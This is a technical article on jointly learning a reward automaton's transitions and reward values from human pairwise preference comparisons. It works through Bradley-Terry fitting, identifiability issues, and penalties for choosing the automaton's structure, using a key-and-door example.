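# Fitting a reward automaton's structure and its reward values jointly to human preference comparisons

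## Reward automata and pairwise comparisons

Reinforcement learning trains an agent, such as a robot or a game-playing program, to collect as much reward as possible. A reward function assigns this reward, a number, to each step of the agent's behaviour. Writing the function by hand is hard for many tasks, so researchers often estimate it from human judgements. Commonly, a person picks the better of two recordings of behaviour, and a learning algorithm searches for a reward function that fits a large collection of these choices.

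Most methods of this kind assume that rewards are Markovian, meaning that the reward at each step depends only on that step. Many ordinary tasks violate this assumption. For example, reaching a locked door is valuable only to someone who already has the key, but the step itself looks the same either way. A reward automaton can represent such tasks. It is a small finite-state machine that changes state in response to events in a trajectory (the record of what the agent observed and did) and gives a reward that depends on its current state. To fit a reward automaton to human comparisons, an algorithm has to estimate both the transitions between states and the rewards from the same data.

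### From trajectories to words

A trajectory may contain thousands of positions, joint angles or camera frames, which a finite-state machine cannot take as input. The machine needs a fixed, finite list of symbols, called an alphabet, and a rule that converts each step of the trajectory into one of them. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020) call this rule a "labelling function" in *Reward Machines*. ("Reward machine" is the usual name for a reward automaton in reinforcement learning.) Their labelling function takes a state, an action and the next state, and returns the set of high-level events true at that moment. Their example is an office laid out as a grid, with eight events: coffee, mail, the office, a decoration underfoot and four marked locations. Each possible set of events is one symbol, so the alphabet has up to 256 symbols.

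The labelling function maps each step of a trajectory to a symbol, which turns the trajectory into a word, a finite sequence of symbols. Two trajectories that take different routes through the building can produce the same word, and the automaton then has to reward them identically. The alphabet therefore has to include everything that a person might care about. Krug and Neider (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines*, point out that this holds even for Markovian tasks: if one location earns a reward, the labelling function must emit a symbol for that location, or no reward machine can express the task. They also object that a user has to build a new labelling function for each environment and task, and they replace it with logical formulas that the machine checks against the raw state. Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2026), in *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State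 Trajectories*, also drop the labels, and recover the machine from raw states and information about the agent's policy. Neither method learns from comparisons. The problem of fitting an automaton to comparisons is usually easier to state when the labelling function is given, so the formulation below assumes one.

### Rewards on states or on transitions

A deterministic finite automaton has a finite set of states, one of which is the start state, and a transition function δ that gives exactly one next state for every pair of current state and input symbol. These make up the structure. A reward automaton adds reward values to either the transitions or the states. A Mealy machine has a reward on each transition, so the reward depends on the current state and the symbol just read. A Moore machine has a reward on each state and gives it when the machine enters that state. With n states and m symbols,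 the Mealy form has n × m reward values and the Moore form has n.

*Joint Inference of Reward Machines and Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Gavran and colleagues, 2019) uses the Mealy form. In a run, the machine begins in the start state, and for each label in the input sequence it outputs a real number as the reward and moves to the next state. The output is therefore a sequence of rewards of the same length as the input. Toro Icarte and colleagues call this a simple reward machine, because their general version outputs a reward function over environment states instead of a number.

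The running example has two symbols, k for picking up a key and d for reaching a door. The door pays 1, but only after the key. As a Mealy machine it needs two states:

| Current state | On reading k | On reading d |
|---|---|---|
| no key (start) | move to "has key", pay 0 | stay, pay 0 |
| has key | stay, pay 0 | stay, pay 1 |

On the word kd, the machine starts in "no key", reads k, outputs a reward of 0 and moves to "has key". It then reads d and outputs a reward of 1. On the word dk, it reads d in "no key" and outputs 0, then reads k, outputs 0 again and moves to "has key". Both words end in the same state but produce different rewards.

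Hsiung, Biswas and Chaudhuri (2023) note in *Automata Learning from Preference and Equivalence Queries* that the two forms are interchangeable. Converting between them can change the number of states, however. A Moore version of the example needs three states: "no key" worth 0, "has key" worth 0 and "door open" worth 1. From "door open", another d leads back to "door open" and a k leads to "has key".

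Toro Icarte and colleagues show that a finite automaton's reward can depend on the history only through distinctions that regular expressions can draw. For example, the automaton can give different rewards before and after the agent picks up its first key, but it cannot make the reward at a door depend on whether the agent has so far picked up more keys than it has reached doors, because that would require an unbounded count.

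### Returns

The return R(w) of a word w is the sum of the rewards that the machine outputs while reading it. In the example, R(kd) = 1 and R(dk) = 0. The word kdd has a return of 2 because this machine outputs a reward of 1 at every visit to the door after k. To reward only the first such visit, a designer would add a state from which the machine outputs no further reward.

Reinforcement learning often discounts rewards, multiplying later ones by successive powers of a factor below 1. Studies of human comparisons often omit discounting. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), a standard reference for learning rewards from comparisons, sums rewards without discounting and notes that this treats the person as indifferent to when things happen within a clip.

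Summing the rewards along a word can give a different score from using only the output of the state in which it ends. Hsiung and colleagues, who learn automata from preferences, use the final state's output. Rahmani and Fu (2025) do the same in *Automata Learning of Preferences over Temporal Logic Formulas from Pairwise Comparisons*, except that their states have ranks instead of values. Under that rule, the three-state Moore machine gives kdk a score of 0, because the word ends in "has key", whereas its return is 1. A finite machine scored on its last state also has only finitely many possible scores, so it cannot score kd, kdd, kddd and so on as 1, 2, 3 and so on without limit, while the two-state machine above can do this by summing a single non-zero reward.

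### The Bradley-Terry model and β

People do not always pick the trajectory with the higher return, and the same person may answer the same question differently on two days. The Bradley-Terry model turns a difference in return into a probability of choice:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(β × (R(A) − R(B))), where sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

If the returns are equal, the probability of preferring A is 50%, and it approaches 100% as A's return rises further above the other's. Christiano and colleagues use this model without a β, which is equivalent to setting β to 1. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, include β as a coefficient for how rational the person is.

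β measures how consistently choices follow the difference in return. For kd against dk the difference is 1, so the probability of choosing kd is 50% at β = 0, 73% at β = 1 and 95% at β = 3. Jeon and colleagues observe that as β grows without bound, the noise disappears and each choice becomes a hard constraint that the chosen trajectory must have at least as high a return as the other.

Comparisons alone cannot determine β, because it only multiplies the rewards in the formula. The predicted probability is 88% whether a door is worth 2 with β = 1 or worth 1 with β = 2. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that estimating β requires a calibration reward function, one whose values the researcher already knows. Researchers usually set β to 1 instead, which makes the scale part of the fitted rewards. A large fitted reward may then mean that people care a great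 deal about an event or only that they agree about it.

The model also simplifies in other ways. Christiano and colleagues found it helpful to assume that people answer at random 10% of the time, because people still make errors when one clip is far better. This assumption caps the predicted probability of any preference at 95%. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) lets β vary between comparisons according to how reliable the feedback seems, on the grounds that a fixed β treats systematic bias as uniform noise. Rahmani and Fu make the more basic objection that a person may find two outcomes incomparable, while a Bradley-Terry model must place both on one scale.

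With a reward automaton, a clip's return can depend on what happened before the clip began. Christiano and colleagues showed people clips of one to two seconds, cut from longer runs. If such a clip contains only d, its return is 1 if the agent already had the key and 0 otherwise, and people can't tell which from the clip alone. Comparing whole trajectories avoids this problem because every word then begins in the start state.

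### Why counting events is not enough

Suppose that an algorithm fits an ordinary memoryless reward to the example, with a value r_k for every key and r_d for every door. Then

R(kd) = r_k + r_d and R(dk) = r_d + r_k.

The difference is zero whatever the values of r_k and r_d, so the model predicts 50%. Neither more data nor a better optimiser changes this. If 73 of 100 people prefer kd, the memoryless model assigns their answers a log-likelihood of −69.3 (100 × ln 0.5). The two-state machine with a door reward of 1 assigns them −58.3.

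Discounting by a factor γ breaks the tie, since the difference becomes (1 − γ)(r_k − r_d) and the memoryless model can rank kd higher if r_k > r_d. But of the one-symbol words k and d, it then wrongly ranks k higher, although neither earns any reward in the example.

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) prove a general theorem that for some environments and some orderings of trajectories, no Markov reward function produces that ordering. Their theorem concerns discounted returns and rewards on the environment's own states, so the key-and-door calculation is a separate and much simpler case of the same kind of failure.

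Early, Bewley and colleagues (2022), in *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning*, measured the effect of this failure in a similar task. An agent moves around a plane and earns reward in a treasure zone only if it has first passed through a key zone, but the recorded state contains only its position. A memoryless network predicted returns with a mean squared error of 7.76. A recurrent network, which carries a vector of hidden information from step to step, reduced the error to 0.39, and its hidden vectors formed separate groups for "key" and "no key". The training data were numerical returns computed from a known reward function, a much richer signal than comparisons, and no human took part. The experiment is good evidence that memory matters in such tasks, but it does not show whether pairwise choices carry enough information to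 recover that memory.

Whether a task needs memory also depends on the alphabet. If the labelling function emitted one symbol for "door with key" and another for "door without key", a one-state machine would be enough. But whoever designed the labelling function would have to know beforehand that the key matters. If nobody knows this, the method has to learn the states from the data together with the rewards.

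### The joint problem

The data are N comparisons, each a pair of words with a record of which one the person chose. Write A_i for the chosen word of pair i and B_i for the other. The task is to find a transition function δ and reward values r that maximise the comparison likelihood, or equivalently its logarithm:

sum over i of log sigmoid(β × (R(A_i) − R(B_i))).

R depends on both unknowns, since the transitions determine which rewards a word collects and the reward values determine how much each contributes. The rewards are real numbers, and fitting them with the transitions held fixed is a convex problem. The transitions form a discrete table. For n states and m symbols, the table can be filled in n^(n × m) ways, which is 16 for two states and two symbols and over a trillion for four states and five symbols, although many of these are the same machine with its states renumbered.

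Solving for either the structure or the rewards first does not work in general. On comparisons of kd with dk, a one-state machine has the same likelihood at every setting of its rewards, so the fitted rewards do not indicate that a second state is missing or which transition should lead to it.

Related work makes the problem easier by changing the evidence or the output. Xu and colleagues observe the reward at every step. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Rewards* (Topper, Velasquez and Atia, 2024) infers transitions and rewards together from expert demonstrations, given the number of states and the possible reward values. Rahmani and Fu start from comparisons, but they require a machine that agrees with every comparison, and they learn ranks. Hsiung and colleagues also assume noiseless preferences, and their teacher reveals the correct value of a word whenever the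 learner's proposed machine assigns the wrong one. *RLAF* (2025) starts with a known automaton that generates the preferences, and the agent learns a reward function from them. None of these methods maximises a Bradley-Terry likelihood over both the transitions and real-valued rewards.

Two methods can fit an automaton's transitions and reward values jointly to preference comparisons. Alternating search proposes a transition table, fits the reward values that make the observed preferences most likely, and keeps or changes the table based on that likelihood. A soft automaton replaces each transition with a probability distribution over next states, so gradient descent can adjust transitions and rewards at the same time.

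## Estimating reward values when the automaton is fixed

When an engineer already knows the automaton's states and transitions, only the reward values need to be fitted to the comparisons. This is much easier than the joint problem because a word's return is a linear function of the reward values. The fit is then a logistic regression, and every local maximum of its likelihood is also a global maximum.

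### Visit counts

Take a Mealy machine with p transitions and call their reward values r_1 to r_p. While the machine reads a word w, it uses transition j some number of times, and this number is the visit count c_j(w). Each use pays r_j, so

R(w) = c_1(w) × r_1 + … + c_p(w) × r_p = c(w) · r.

A program can find the counts by running the machine once on each word, before estimating the rewards. For a Moore machine, it counts entries into each state instead.

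The two-state key-and-door machine has four transitions. Their visit counts for the four words of length two are:

| Word | k in "no key" | d in "no key" | k in "has key" | d in "has key" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| kk | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| kd | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| dk | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| dd | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The words kd and dk differ only in the state from which the agent reaches the door, so the difference between their returns is the value of reaching the door with the key minus the value of reaching it without the key.

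*Online Compatible Reward Identification from Preference Feedback* (Drago, Mussi and Metelli, 2026) uses a similar representation for ordinary Markovian rewards. It writes each trajectory as a vector of zeros and ones that marks which state and action occurred at each time step, and each comparison as the difference between two such vectors. It considers only Markovian rewards because, if a person's score for a trajectory could be anything, a learner would need to see every trajectory in at least one comparison, and the number of trajectories grows exponentially with their length. A fixed automaton lets rewards depend on earlier steps but has only n × m unknown values, however long the words are.

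### The logistic fit

For comparison i, let x_i = c(A_i) − c(B_i), the visit counts of the chosen word minus those of the rejected one. The logarithm of the comparison likelihood becomes

L(r) = sum over i of log sigmoid(β × x_i · r).

This is a logistic regression with no intercept and with the differences in visit counts as its inputs. Write p_i = sigmoid(β × x_i · r) for the probability that the model gives to the choice the person actually made. The gradient is

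∇L(r) = β × sum over i of (1 − p_i) × x_i.

A choice that the model already predicts with near certainty adds almost nothing to this sum. A choice that the model considers unlikely adds a lot, and it raises the values of the transitions that the chosen word used more often. Differentiating again gives the matrix

−β² × sum over i of p_i × (1 − p_i) × x_i x_iᵀ,

which has no positive eigenvalues. L is therefore concave, and any point where the gradient is zero is a global maximum. Standard methods such as gradient ascent or Newton's method can find it from any starting point, if it exists.

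The log-likelihood's concavity depends on using the plain Bradley-Terry model. If the model also assumes that people answer at random 10% of the time, as Christiano and colleagues do, the log-likelihood of a choice levels off instead of falling steadily as the prediction gets worse. The log-likelihood is then no longer concave, so an optimiser may need several starting points.

### Nine out of ten, and ten out of ten

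Suppose that ten people compare kd with dk and nine prefer kd. Write g for the gap in return. The log-likelihood is

9 × log sigmoid(βg) + log sigmoid(−βg),

and its derivative is zero when the predicted probability equals the observed share, sigmoid(βg) = 0.9. Solving for g gives

g = ln(0.9 / 0.1) / β = ln 9 / β ≈ 2.2 / β.

With β = 1, a door with the key is worth 2.2 more than a door without it. This estimate is imprecise because it comes from only ten answers. The usual normal approximation gives a standard error of about 1.05 / β and a 95% interval from roughly 0.1 / β to 4.3 / β.

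If all ten people prefer kd, the log-likelihood is 10 × log sigmoid(βg). It keeps rising as g grows and never reaches its upper limit of zero, so no finite estimate maximises it. Statisticians call this separation. It happens whenever some set of reward values ranks every chosen word above the rejected one, because doubling those values then makes every observed choice more probable. Separation often occurs when the answers are few and consistent, or when the automaton has many transitions and there are few comparisons.

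The usual remedy is to subtract a penalty such as (λ/2) × (sum of squared reward values), which is equivalent to a Gaussian prior centred on zero with variance 1/λ. The penalised function has one maximum. With β = 1 and ten unanimous answers, the estimated gap is about 2.1 for λ = 1 and about 3.9 for λ = 0.1. The answers determine which transition gets the higher value, but the size of the gap depends largely on the penalty. The penalty also splits the gap evenly between the two transitions, so for λ = 1 the fit assigns about +1.06 to reaching a door with the key and −1.06 to reaching one without it, although nobody has said they dislike reaching a door without a key.

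### What comparisons leave undetermined

The even split is possible because the comparison of kd with dk depends on only one combination of the four reward values. In general, a change v in the reward values is undetectable from the comparisons if x_i · v = 0 for every pair. As Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) note in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, the underlying reason is that Bradley-Terry scores are unique only up to a constant, since the model uses only their differences. In an automaton, several different changes to the reward values can shift all the compared returns by the same constant.

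As with any Bradley-Terry model, the fit gives the reward values only in units of 1/β. Drago and colleagues show that recovering even this scale depends on people being inconsistent. If everyone always picks the word with the higher return, multiplying all the rewards by any positive number leaves every choice the same.

Adding a constant b to the reward of every transition changes a word's return by b times the word's length. If the two words in each pair have equal length, both returns change by the same amount and the predicted probabilities stay the same. Drago and colleagues study trajectories of one fixed length, with rewards that may differ between time steps, and find one such free constant for each time step. An automaton uses the same reward values at every step, so it has only one free constant. For example, comparisons among the four words in the table determine all the differences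 between the four reward values, but not their overall level.

The level matters if an agent can influence how long an episode lasts. If b is positive, the agent gains by delaying the end, and if b is negative, it gains by finishing early, even if that means failing. Comparing words of different lengths removes the ambiguity. In this machine, comparing k with kk is enough, because they differ only by one extra key.

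We can assign a number Φ(q), called a potential, to each state q and add Φ(next state) − Φ(current state) to the reward on every transition. The intermediate terms cancel along a word, so its return changes by Φ(last state) − Φ(start state). All words begin in the same start state, so if the two words of each pair also end in states of equal potential, their returns change by the same amount and we cannot detect the change from the comparisons.

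To see what this does to a task, take a version of the example that rewards only the first door after the key. It has three states, "no key", "has key" and "done", and the machine stays in "done" once it gets there. Set the potential of "has key" to 1 and the others to 0. The potential moves the whole reward from the door to the key:

| Transition | Door version | Key version |
|---|---|---|
| k, from "no key" to "has key" | 0 | 1 |
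| d, from "has key" to "done" | 1 | 0 |
| all others | 0 | 0 |

Both versions give kd a return of 1 and dd a return of 0. If people compare only attempts that finished the task or never touched the key, the two versions have the same likelihood, however many people answer. Comparing kd with dk distinguishes them, because dk ends with the key in hand. With β = 1, the door version predicts that 73% of people prefer kd, and the key version predicts 50%.

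An agent trained on the door version fetches the key and opens the door. An agent trained on the key version collects all its reward when it picks up the key, so it has no reason to go to the door, and if each step carries a small penalty, it stops where it is. Opening the door would benefit both agents equally only if every training episode continued until the machine reached "done". With a time limit, an episode can end in "has key", where the potentials no longer cancel.

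Reinforcement learning researchers often add such potentials on purpose to give an agent earlier feedback, as one baseline in *RLAF* does with a potential on automaton states. In a fit to comparisons, such potentials can also appear unintentionally. A penalty does not solve the problem. Among the versions that give a reward of φ for the key and 1 − φ for the door, the squared penalty is smallest at φ = 0.5, so the fit would give half the reward to each. That split has nothing to do with what people want, which affects what a person can conclude from reading the automaton.

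### Choosing pairs that determine the values

Apart from the scale, all of these ambiguities come from the choice of pairs. In the two-state machine, four pairs are enough to determine all four reward values in units of 1/β: k against d, k against kk, k against kd, and d against dd. In a real environment, some of these words may be hard or impossible to produce. Drago and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in their work, which assumes that a learner can construct any trajectory.

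Under that assumption, the paper derives how many comparisons a learner needs for Markovian rewards with S states, A actions and H time steps. If people choose without noise and the learner fixes all its questions in advance, it needs at least H × SA × (SA − 1) / 2 comparisons in the worst case. If it can choose each question after seeing the previous answers, the lower bound falls to the order of H × SA × log₂(SA), as in sorting a list. Leaving out one necessary comparison can produce an error as large as the largest possible reward.

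Noise in people's answers makes differences in return measurable. If a learner knew the exact probability p that people prefer one trajectory to another, ln(p / (1 − p)) would give the gap in return, and H × (SA − 1) comparisons would be enough. In practice, the learner has to estimate p from repeated answers, and some pairs need many more answers than others because ln(p / (1 − p)) is least sensitive to errors in p at p = 0.5 and very steep near 0 and 1. Estimating a gap with a standard error of 0.1 / β takes about 400 answers if people are evenly divided, 1,100 if 90% agree and 10,000 if 99% agree.

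Drago and colleagues reach a similar conclusion with a formal bound that grows with the inverse square of p × (1 − p) for the most one-sided pair. The best set of questions compares each option with its neighbour in the reward ranking. Since this ranking is unknown beforehand, their algorithm starts with all candidate pairs and discards the poor ones as answers arrive. They suggest that the difficulty of learning from near-unanimous pairs may be a limitation of the Bradley-Terry model itself.

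Pukdee and colleagues appear to recommend the opposite, because they find that larger gaps between scores make learning easier. But they measure how often a fitted model puts two options in the right order, whereas Drago and colleagues want to estimate the reward values themselves. Larger gaps help with ordering because a moderate error cannot reverse them. A fitted automaton may therefore predict choices well even if its individual reward values are imprecise.

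The other factor in Pukdee and colleagues' analysis is connectivity, which measures how well the compared pairs cover the differences that matter in later use. For a score that is linear in known features, such as visit counts, connectivity is the smallest eigenvalue of a covariance matrix. Connectivity is zero if some change in the reward values affects no compared pair but alters the ranking of words that matter later, as with the key and door versions above.

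They tested these ideas by training linear reward models on language-model embeddings, using 10,000 preference pairs from each of four public datasets. They evaluated all four models on UltraFeedback, a general instruction-following dataset, after relabelling its test set with another reward model. The model trained on HH-RLHF had larger margins than the one trained on SHP (10.8 against 8.8), but it had lower connectivity (3.3 against 15.1, in units of 10⁻⁴) and was less accurate (74.0% against 78.4%). Training on UltraFeedback gave the highest accuracy, 82.2%, with the largest margins and the second-highest connectivity. Four text datasets are weak evidence about automata, but an engineer can compute connectivity from visit counts before asking anyone a question.

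### When the fixed structure is wrong

We have assumed so far that the automaton has the right states and transitions. If it does not, the logistic fit still has a solution, but the solution depends on which pairs people compared. Pukdee and colleagues prove that maximising the Bradley-Terry likelihood finds the model whose predicted choice probabilities are closest to the true ones. Closeness here means the Kullback-Leibler divergence (a standard measure of the difference between two distributions) averaged over the compared pairs, so pairs that occur more often have more weight.

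A one-state machine can give a door a value that is wrong in every situation and depends on the mix of comparisons. Suppose that a door is worth 1 with the key and 0 without it, and that β = 1. People compare kd with k, where the true gap is 1, and dd with d, where it is 0. The one-state machine has a single door value for both. With plenty of data, the fitted value is about 0.47 if the two comparisons are equally common, and about 0.89 if 90% of the comparisons are kd against k.

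Pukdee and colleagues checked their result on synthetic data by altering the true choice probabilities so that no Bradley-Terry model could reproduce them. With 131,072 comparisons, the fitted scores came as close to the predicted solution as they did with unaltered data, but the average error in the choice probabilities was 6.6 percentage points, compared with 2.8 for the unaltered data. More data brings the fit closer to the best available model but does not remove the error caused by the model having the wrong form.

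### Published methods that start from a known structure

Several published methods fit numerical values to a structure written by hand. Their results show that good values matter even when the structure is right, although none of these methods uses the logistic fit described above.

In *A Hierarchical Bayesian Approach to Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machine*, Zhou and Li (2022) learn reward values from expert demonstrations. An engineer designs the machine and leaves the rewards as blanks, which they call holes. Their machines can also count events and test logical conditions on the trajectory so far, and some of these conditions contain holes. The return is therefore no longer a sum of visit counts times rewards, and it is not differentiable with respect to the holes.

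The algorithm gets around this by training an intermediary neural reward function to tell the expert's trajectories from those of an agent in training. A second network generates values for the holes, and the algorithm adjusts this network until the machine's rewards are close to those of the neural function. The agent then trains on the most likely values, and the cycle repeats. The engineer can also impose inequalities on the values. For example, requiring that the reward for picking up a key plus the penalty for dropping it unused not exceed zero prevents the agent from earning reward by picking up and dropping the key repeatedly.

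Zhou and Li tested the method in three grid-world tasks with keys, doors and hidden objects. In the simplest, Door-Key, which is close to the running example, the agent has to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. With ten demonstrations, the method trained successful agents in all three tasks, whereas agents trained with two standard methods that learn a neural reward from demonstrations had returns close to zero. With a single demonstration, the method's agents still averaged a return of at least 0.8 in two tasks and 0.7 in the hardest. Values learned in an 8 × 8 Door-Key grid also worked in a 16 × 16 grid.

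As a control, Zhou and Li trained agents on three random sets of reward values that satisfied all the engineer's inequalities. In the large Door-Key grid, these agents learned something, but much less than agents trained on the fitted values. In a harder task with a hidden key, they learned nothing. When Zhou and Li instead removed the inequalities, the method still worked in Door-Key but failed in the other two tasks. Restoring only the sign of each reward recovered similar performance. Correct transitions were therefore not sufficient, and in the harder tasks the demonstrations had to be combined with some prior knowledge of the rewards. The experiments measure only how well the agents perform, so they do not show that the fitted values match anyone's actual preferences.

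*RLAF* uses an automaton in place of human judges. Its basic version scores a trajectory by the number of subtasks completed in the right order, minus a small multiple of the distance to the next subtask. The trajectory with the higher score wins the comparison. The learned reward function takes the environment's state, the automaton's state and the action, so it is more flexible than one number per transition but harder to interpret.

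The training loss also differs from the Bradley-Terry likelihood. It is max(0, m − (return of winner − return of loser)), which is zero once the winner's return exceeds the loser's by the chosen margin m. This keeps the rewards from diverging when the comparisons are unanimous, but the size of the rewards then reflects m rather than how often people agree.

The experiments covered four small grid worlds, a hill-climbing task with limited energy and a simulated warehouse robot with a 12-dimensional state. In the last two, agents trained on the learned rewards outperformed all the baselines, including hand-written rewards and a reward machine with hand-set values. Two details weaken the comparison. The generated preferences used the distance to the next subtask, which the hand-written reward did not include. The paper also gives the reward machine's value for a correct transition as 1 in the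 main text but 5 in the appendix.

A second scoring rule in *RLAF* adds up a value for each automaton transition along the trajectory, as the return of a reward automaton does. The values come from an agent trained on a simpler version of the task. Over 200 trajectories in one of the grid worlds, the scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the reward collected and a rank correlation of 0.92 with the number of subtasks completed. In a test on 200 partial trajectories, agents continuing from the higher-scoring half completed the task 94% of the time, compared with 73% for the lower-scoring half. These results support using sums of transition values to rank trajectories, but the values came from observed rewards in the simpler task, not from comparisons.

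*Safe and Optimal Learning from Preferences via Weighted Temporal Logic* (Karagulle, Vasile and Ozay, 2025) starts from a formula instead of an automaton. The formula states requirements over time, such as "reach region A or B within ten seconds, then region C, and never enter the unsafe region". Each part of the formula and each moment in time has a positive weight, and a trajectory's score combines the weighted parts by taking minima and maxima, not sums. Because the weights are positive, they cannot change whether a trajectory satisfies the formula, and an unsafe trajectory never scores higher than a safe one, whatever the preferences in the data.

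The method looks for weights that put as many pairs as possible in the right order. Taking logarithms turns the products of weights and scores into sums, so a mixed-integer linear programming solver can search for the best weights. This objective ignores the strength of a preference. If nine people prefer kd and one prefers dk, any positive gap, whether 0.01 or 100, matches nine of the ten answers, while the logistic fit gives a gap of 2.2 / β.

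Karagulle and colleagues first tested their method on a simulated robot with five pairs of trajectories, and found that reversing a single preference changed the robot's path. Their larger test used Formula 1 results from Monza, with the finishing order converted into pairs. They trained on the 2021, 2022 and 2024 races and tested on the 2025 race. Without the cars that failed to start or finish, the method ordered 92.9% of training pairs and 81.7% of test pairs correctly. Picking the best of 10,000 random sets of weights gave averages of 86.7% and 82.5%, so the method's better fit to the training races did not improve its accuracy on the 2025 race. With those cars included, the method reached 85.3% on both, compared with 81.2% and 78.8% for random weights.

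The choice of formula had a larger effect. Leaving out the part about lap times and including all cars gave a training accuracy of 90.2%, but test accuracy fell to 64.7%. The solver had a four-hour limit, so the reported weights may not be optimal even for the training data. The logistic fit for a fixed automaton takes much less computation, which matters when an algorithm has to repeat it for many candidate structures.

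## Choosing the states and transitions from comparison data

Suppose now that nobody knows the automaton's transitions. For any one table of transitions, the logistic fit finds the best reward values, so an algorithm can score the table by how well it explains the comparisons with those values. This score is the structure's profile likelihood. For a transition function δ, its logarithm is

ℓ(δ) = max over r of L(δ, r),

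where L(δ, r) is the log-likelihood of the comparisons under transitions δ and reward values r. If the answers are unanimous and no maximum exists, ℓ(δ) is the limit that the log-likelihood approaches. The unit is the nat. A structure that scores one nat higher makes the observed answers about 2.7 times as probable.

### Why a larger machine never fits worse

An algorithm cannot choose a structure by profile likelihood alone, because a larger machine can always do at least as well as a smaller one. Suppose we add to any machine a copy q′ of one of its states, q, with the same next state and reward as q for every symbol. We then redirect some of the transitions that lead into q to q′. A word that reaches the copy collects the same rewards as before, so every return and predicted choice stays the same. The larger machine therefore matches the smaller one's likelihood, and refitting its rewards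 cannot lower it. The same argument works for a Moore machine if the copy has the same state reward as q.

The fit stops improving once the machine is a prefix tree, with a separate state for every prefix of every word in the data. The reward on a word's last step can then give that word any return, so the tree fits as well as a Bradley-Terry model with a free score for each word, and no automaton can fit better. But the tree has no basis for scoring a word that nobody compared, so choosing a useful structure requires penalizing size.

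### One state or two

In the earlier example, nine of ten people prefer kd to dk. A one-state machine always predicts 50%, so its log profile likelihood is 10 × ln 0.5 = −6.93. The two-state key-and-door machine can match the observed 90%, which gives 9 × ln 0.9 + ln 0.1 = −3.25, an improvement of 3.68 nats.

The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) is a common test of whether such a gain is large enough. It penalizes each fitted parameter by (1/2) × ln N, where N is the number of comparisons. These answers depend on only one combination of the two-state machine's four reward values, and on none in the one-state machine. The second state therefore adds one parameter and a penalty of (1/2) × ln 10 = 1.15, which the gain easily exceeds. With more varied data, the number of parameters to count is the rank of the matrix whose rows are the differences in visit counts.

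BIC includes a penalty for the reward values but not for the choice of transitions. Two states and two symbols allow 16 transition tables. If all 16 are equally plausible beforehand, choosing one adds ln 16 = 2.77 nats to the penalty, for a total of 3.92 nats. The second state does not improve the fit enough to offset this total.

| Answers for kd | Gain from second state | Charge for rewards | Charge for rewards and table |
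|---|---|---|---|
| 6 of 10 | 0.20 | 1.15 | 3.92 |
| 9 of 10 | 3.68 | 1.15 | 3.92 |
| 18 of 20 | 7.36 | 1.50 | 4.27 |

With twice as many answers and the same 90% share, the second state passes the stricter test. The gain grows in proportion to the number of answers, while the penalty for rewards grows only with the logarithm of that number and the penalty for the table stays fixed. When the preference is weaker, at 60% agreement, each answer adds only 0.02 nats, so the second state needs about 280 answers to pass.

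The stricter test also produces fewer false alarms. Suppose people are indifferent between the two words. With the penalty for rewards alone, a split of 8 to 2 in either direction justifies a second state, and a split at least that uneven happens by chance 11% of the time. With the penalty for the table as well, all ten answers must agree, which happens by chance 0.2% of the time.

### What to charge for the structure

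The ln 16 penalty is arguably too large, because in four of the 16 tables both transitions from the start state lead back to it, so no word ever reaches the second state. Leaving out these four reduces the table's penalty to ln 12 = 2.48 and the total to 3.64, so the second state now passes by 0.04 nats. But BIC is an approximation for large N. If every predicted share from 0% to 100% is equally likely beforehand, the exact penalty for the reward values is 1.45 instead of 1.15, and the second state fails again. For ten unanimous answers, the exact penalty is 2.40, about twice the BIC penalty.

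With so little data, it is more useful to separate two questions, one of which is whether the answers support adding a second state. All 12 of the remaining tables distinguish kd from dk and reach the same log-likelihood of −3.25, so averaging over the 16 tables loses only about ln(16/12) = 0.29 nats. By this measure, nine answers out of ten are reasonable evidence for a second state.

These ten answers cannot determine which table is right. For example, one of the 12 tables tracks doors instead of keys, moving to its second state at the first door and staying there. It fits the answers by making a key worth 2.2 / β more before the first door than after it. No size penalty can separate this table from the intended one, because both have two states and the same likelihood.

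Further comparisons can distinguish the key-and-door table from the table that remembers doors. With summed rewards, two prefixes u and v can lead to the same state only if every continuation adds the same reward after both. For any continuations x and y, people must therefore prefer ux to uy as often as they prefer vx to vy. In the table that remembers doors, the empty word and k both lead to the start state, so people should prefer d to k as often as they prefer kd to kk. If the key-and-door machine generated the answers, with a door reward of 1 and β = 1, 50% of answers would favor d over k and 73% would favor kd over kk. With 40 answers to each question, the key-and-door table's expected log-likelihood advantage is 2.3 nats, just above the BIC penalty of 2.2 for the extra combination of rewards it uses.

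An engineer could avoid explicit penalties on the structure's size by scoring each structure on comparisons held out from the fit. The fit would then need a penalty on the reward values. If the held-out answer comes from the one person who preferred dk, the other nine answers are unanimous, and without a penalty the predicted probability of the held-out answer falls to zero.

### The number of structures

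An automaton with n states and m symbols has n^(n × m) possible transition tables. With three symbols, that is 19,683 tables for three states and 16,777,216 for four. Many of these are duplicates, because renumbering the states other than the fixed start state gives up to (n − 1)! copies of the same machine. Removing the copies and the tables with unreachable states leaves 7,965 tables for three states and 2,128,064 for four.

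If each logistic fit takes one millisecond, a computer could try every three-state machine in eight seconds and every four-state machine in 35 minutes. There are about 915 million distinct five-state machines, so searching them all would take more than ten days.

These counts also affect the choice of size penalty. If an engineer treats all tables with three symbols and up to four states as equally plausible, the choice seems neutral but strongly favours large machines, because over 99.8% of those tables have four states. Spreading the probability evenly over sizes first, and then over the tables of each size, avoids this problem. The resulting penalty for n states and m symbols is n × m × ln n. With three symbols, that is 9.9 nats for three states and 16.6 nats for four.

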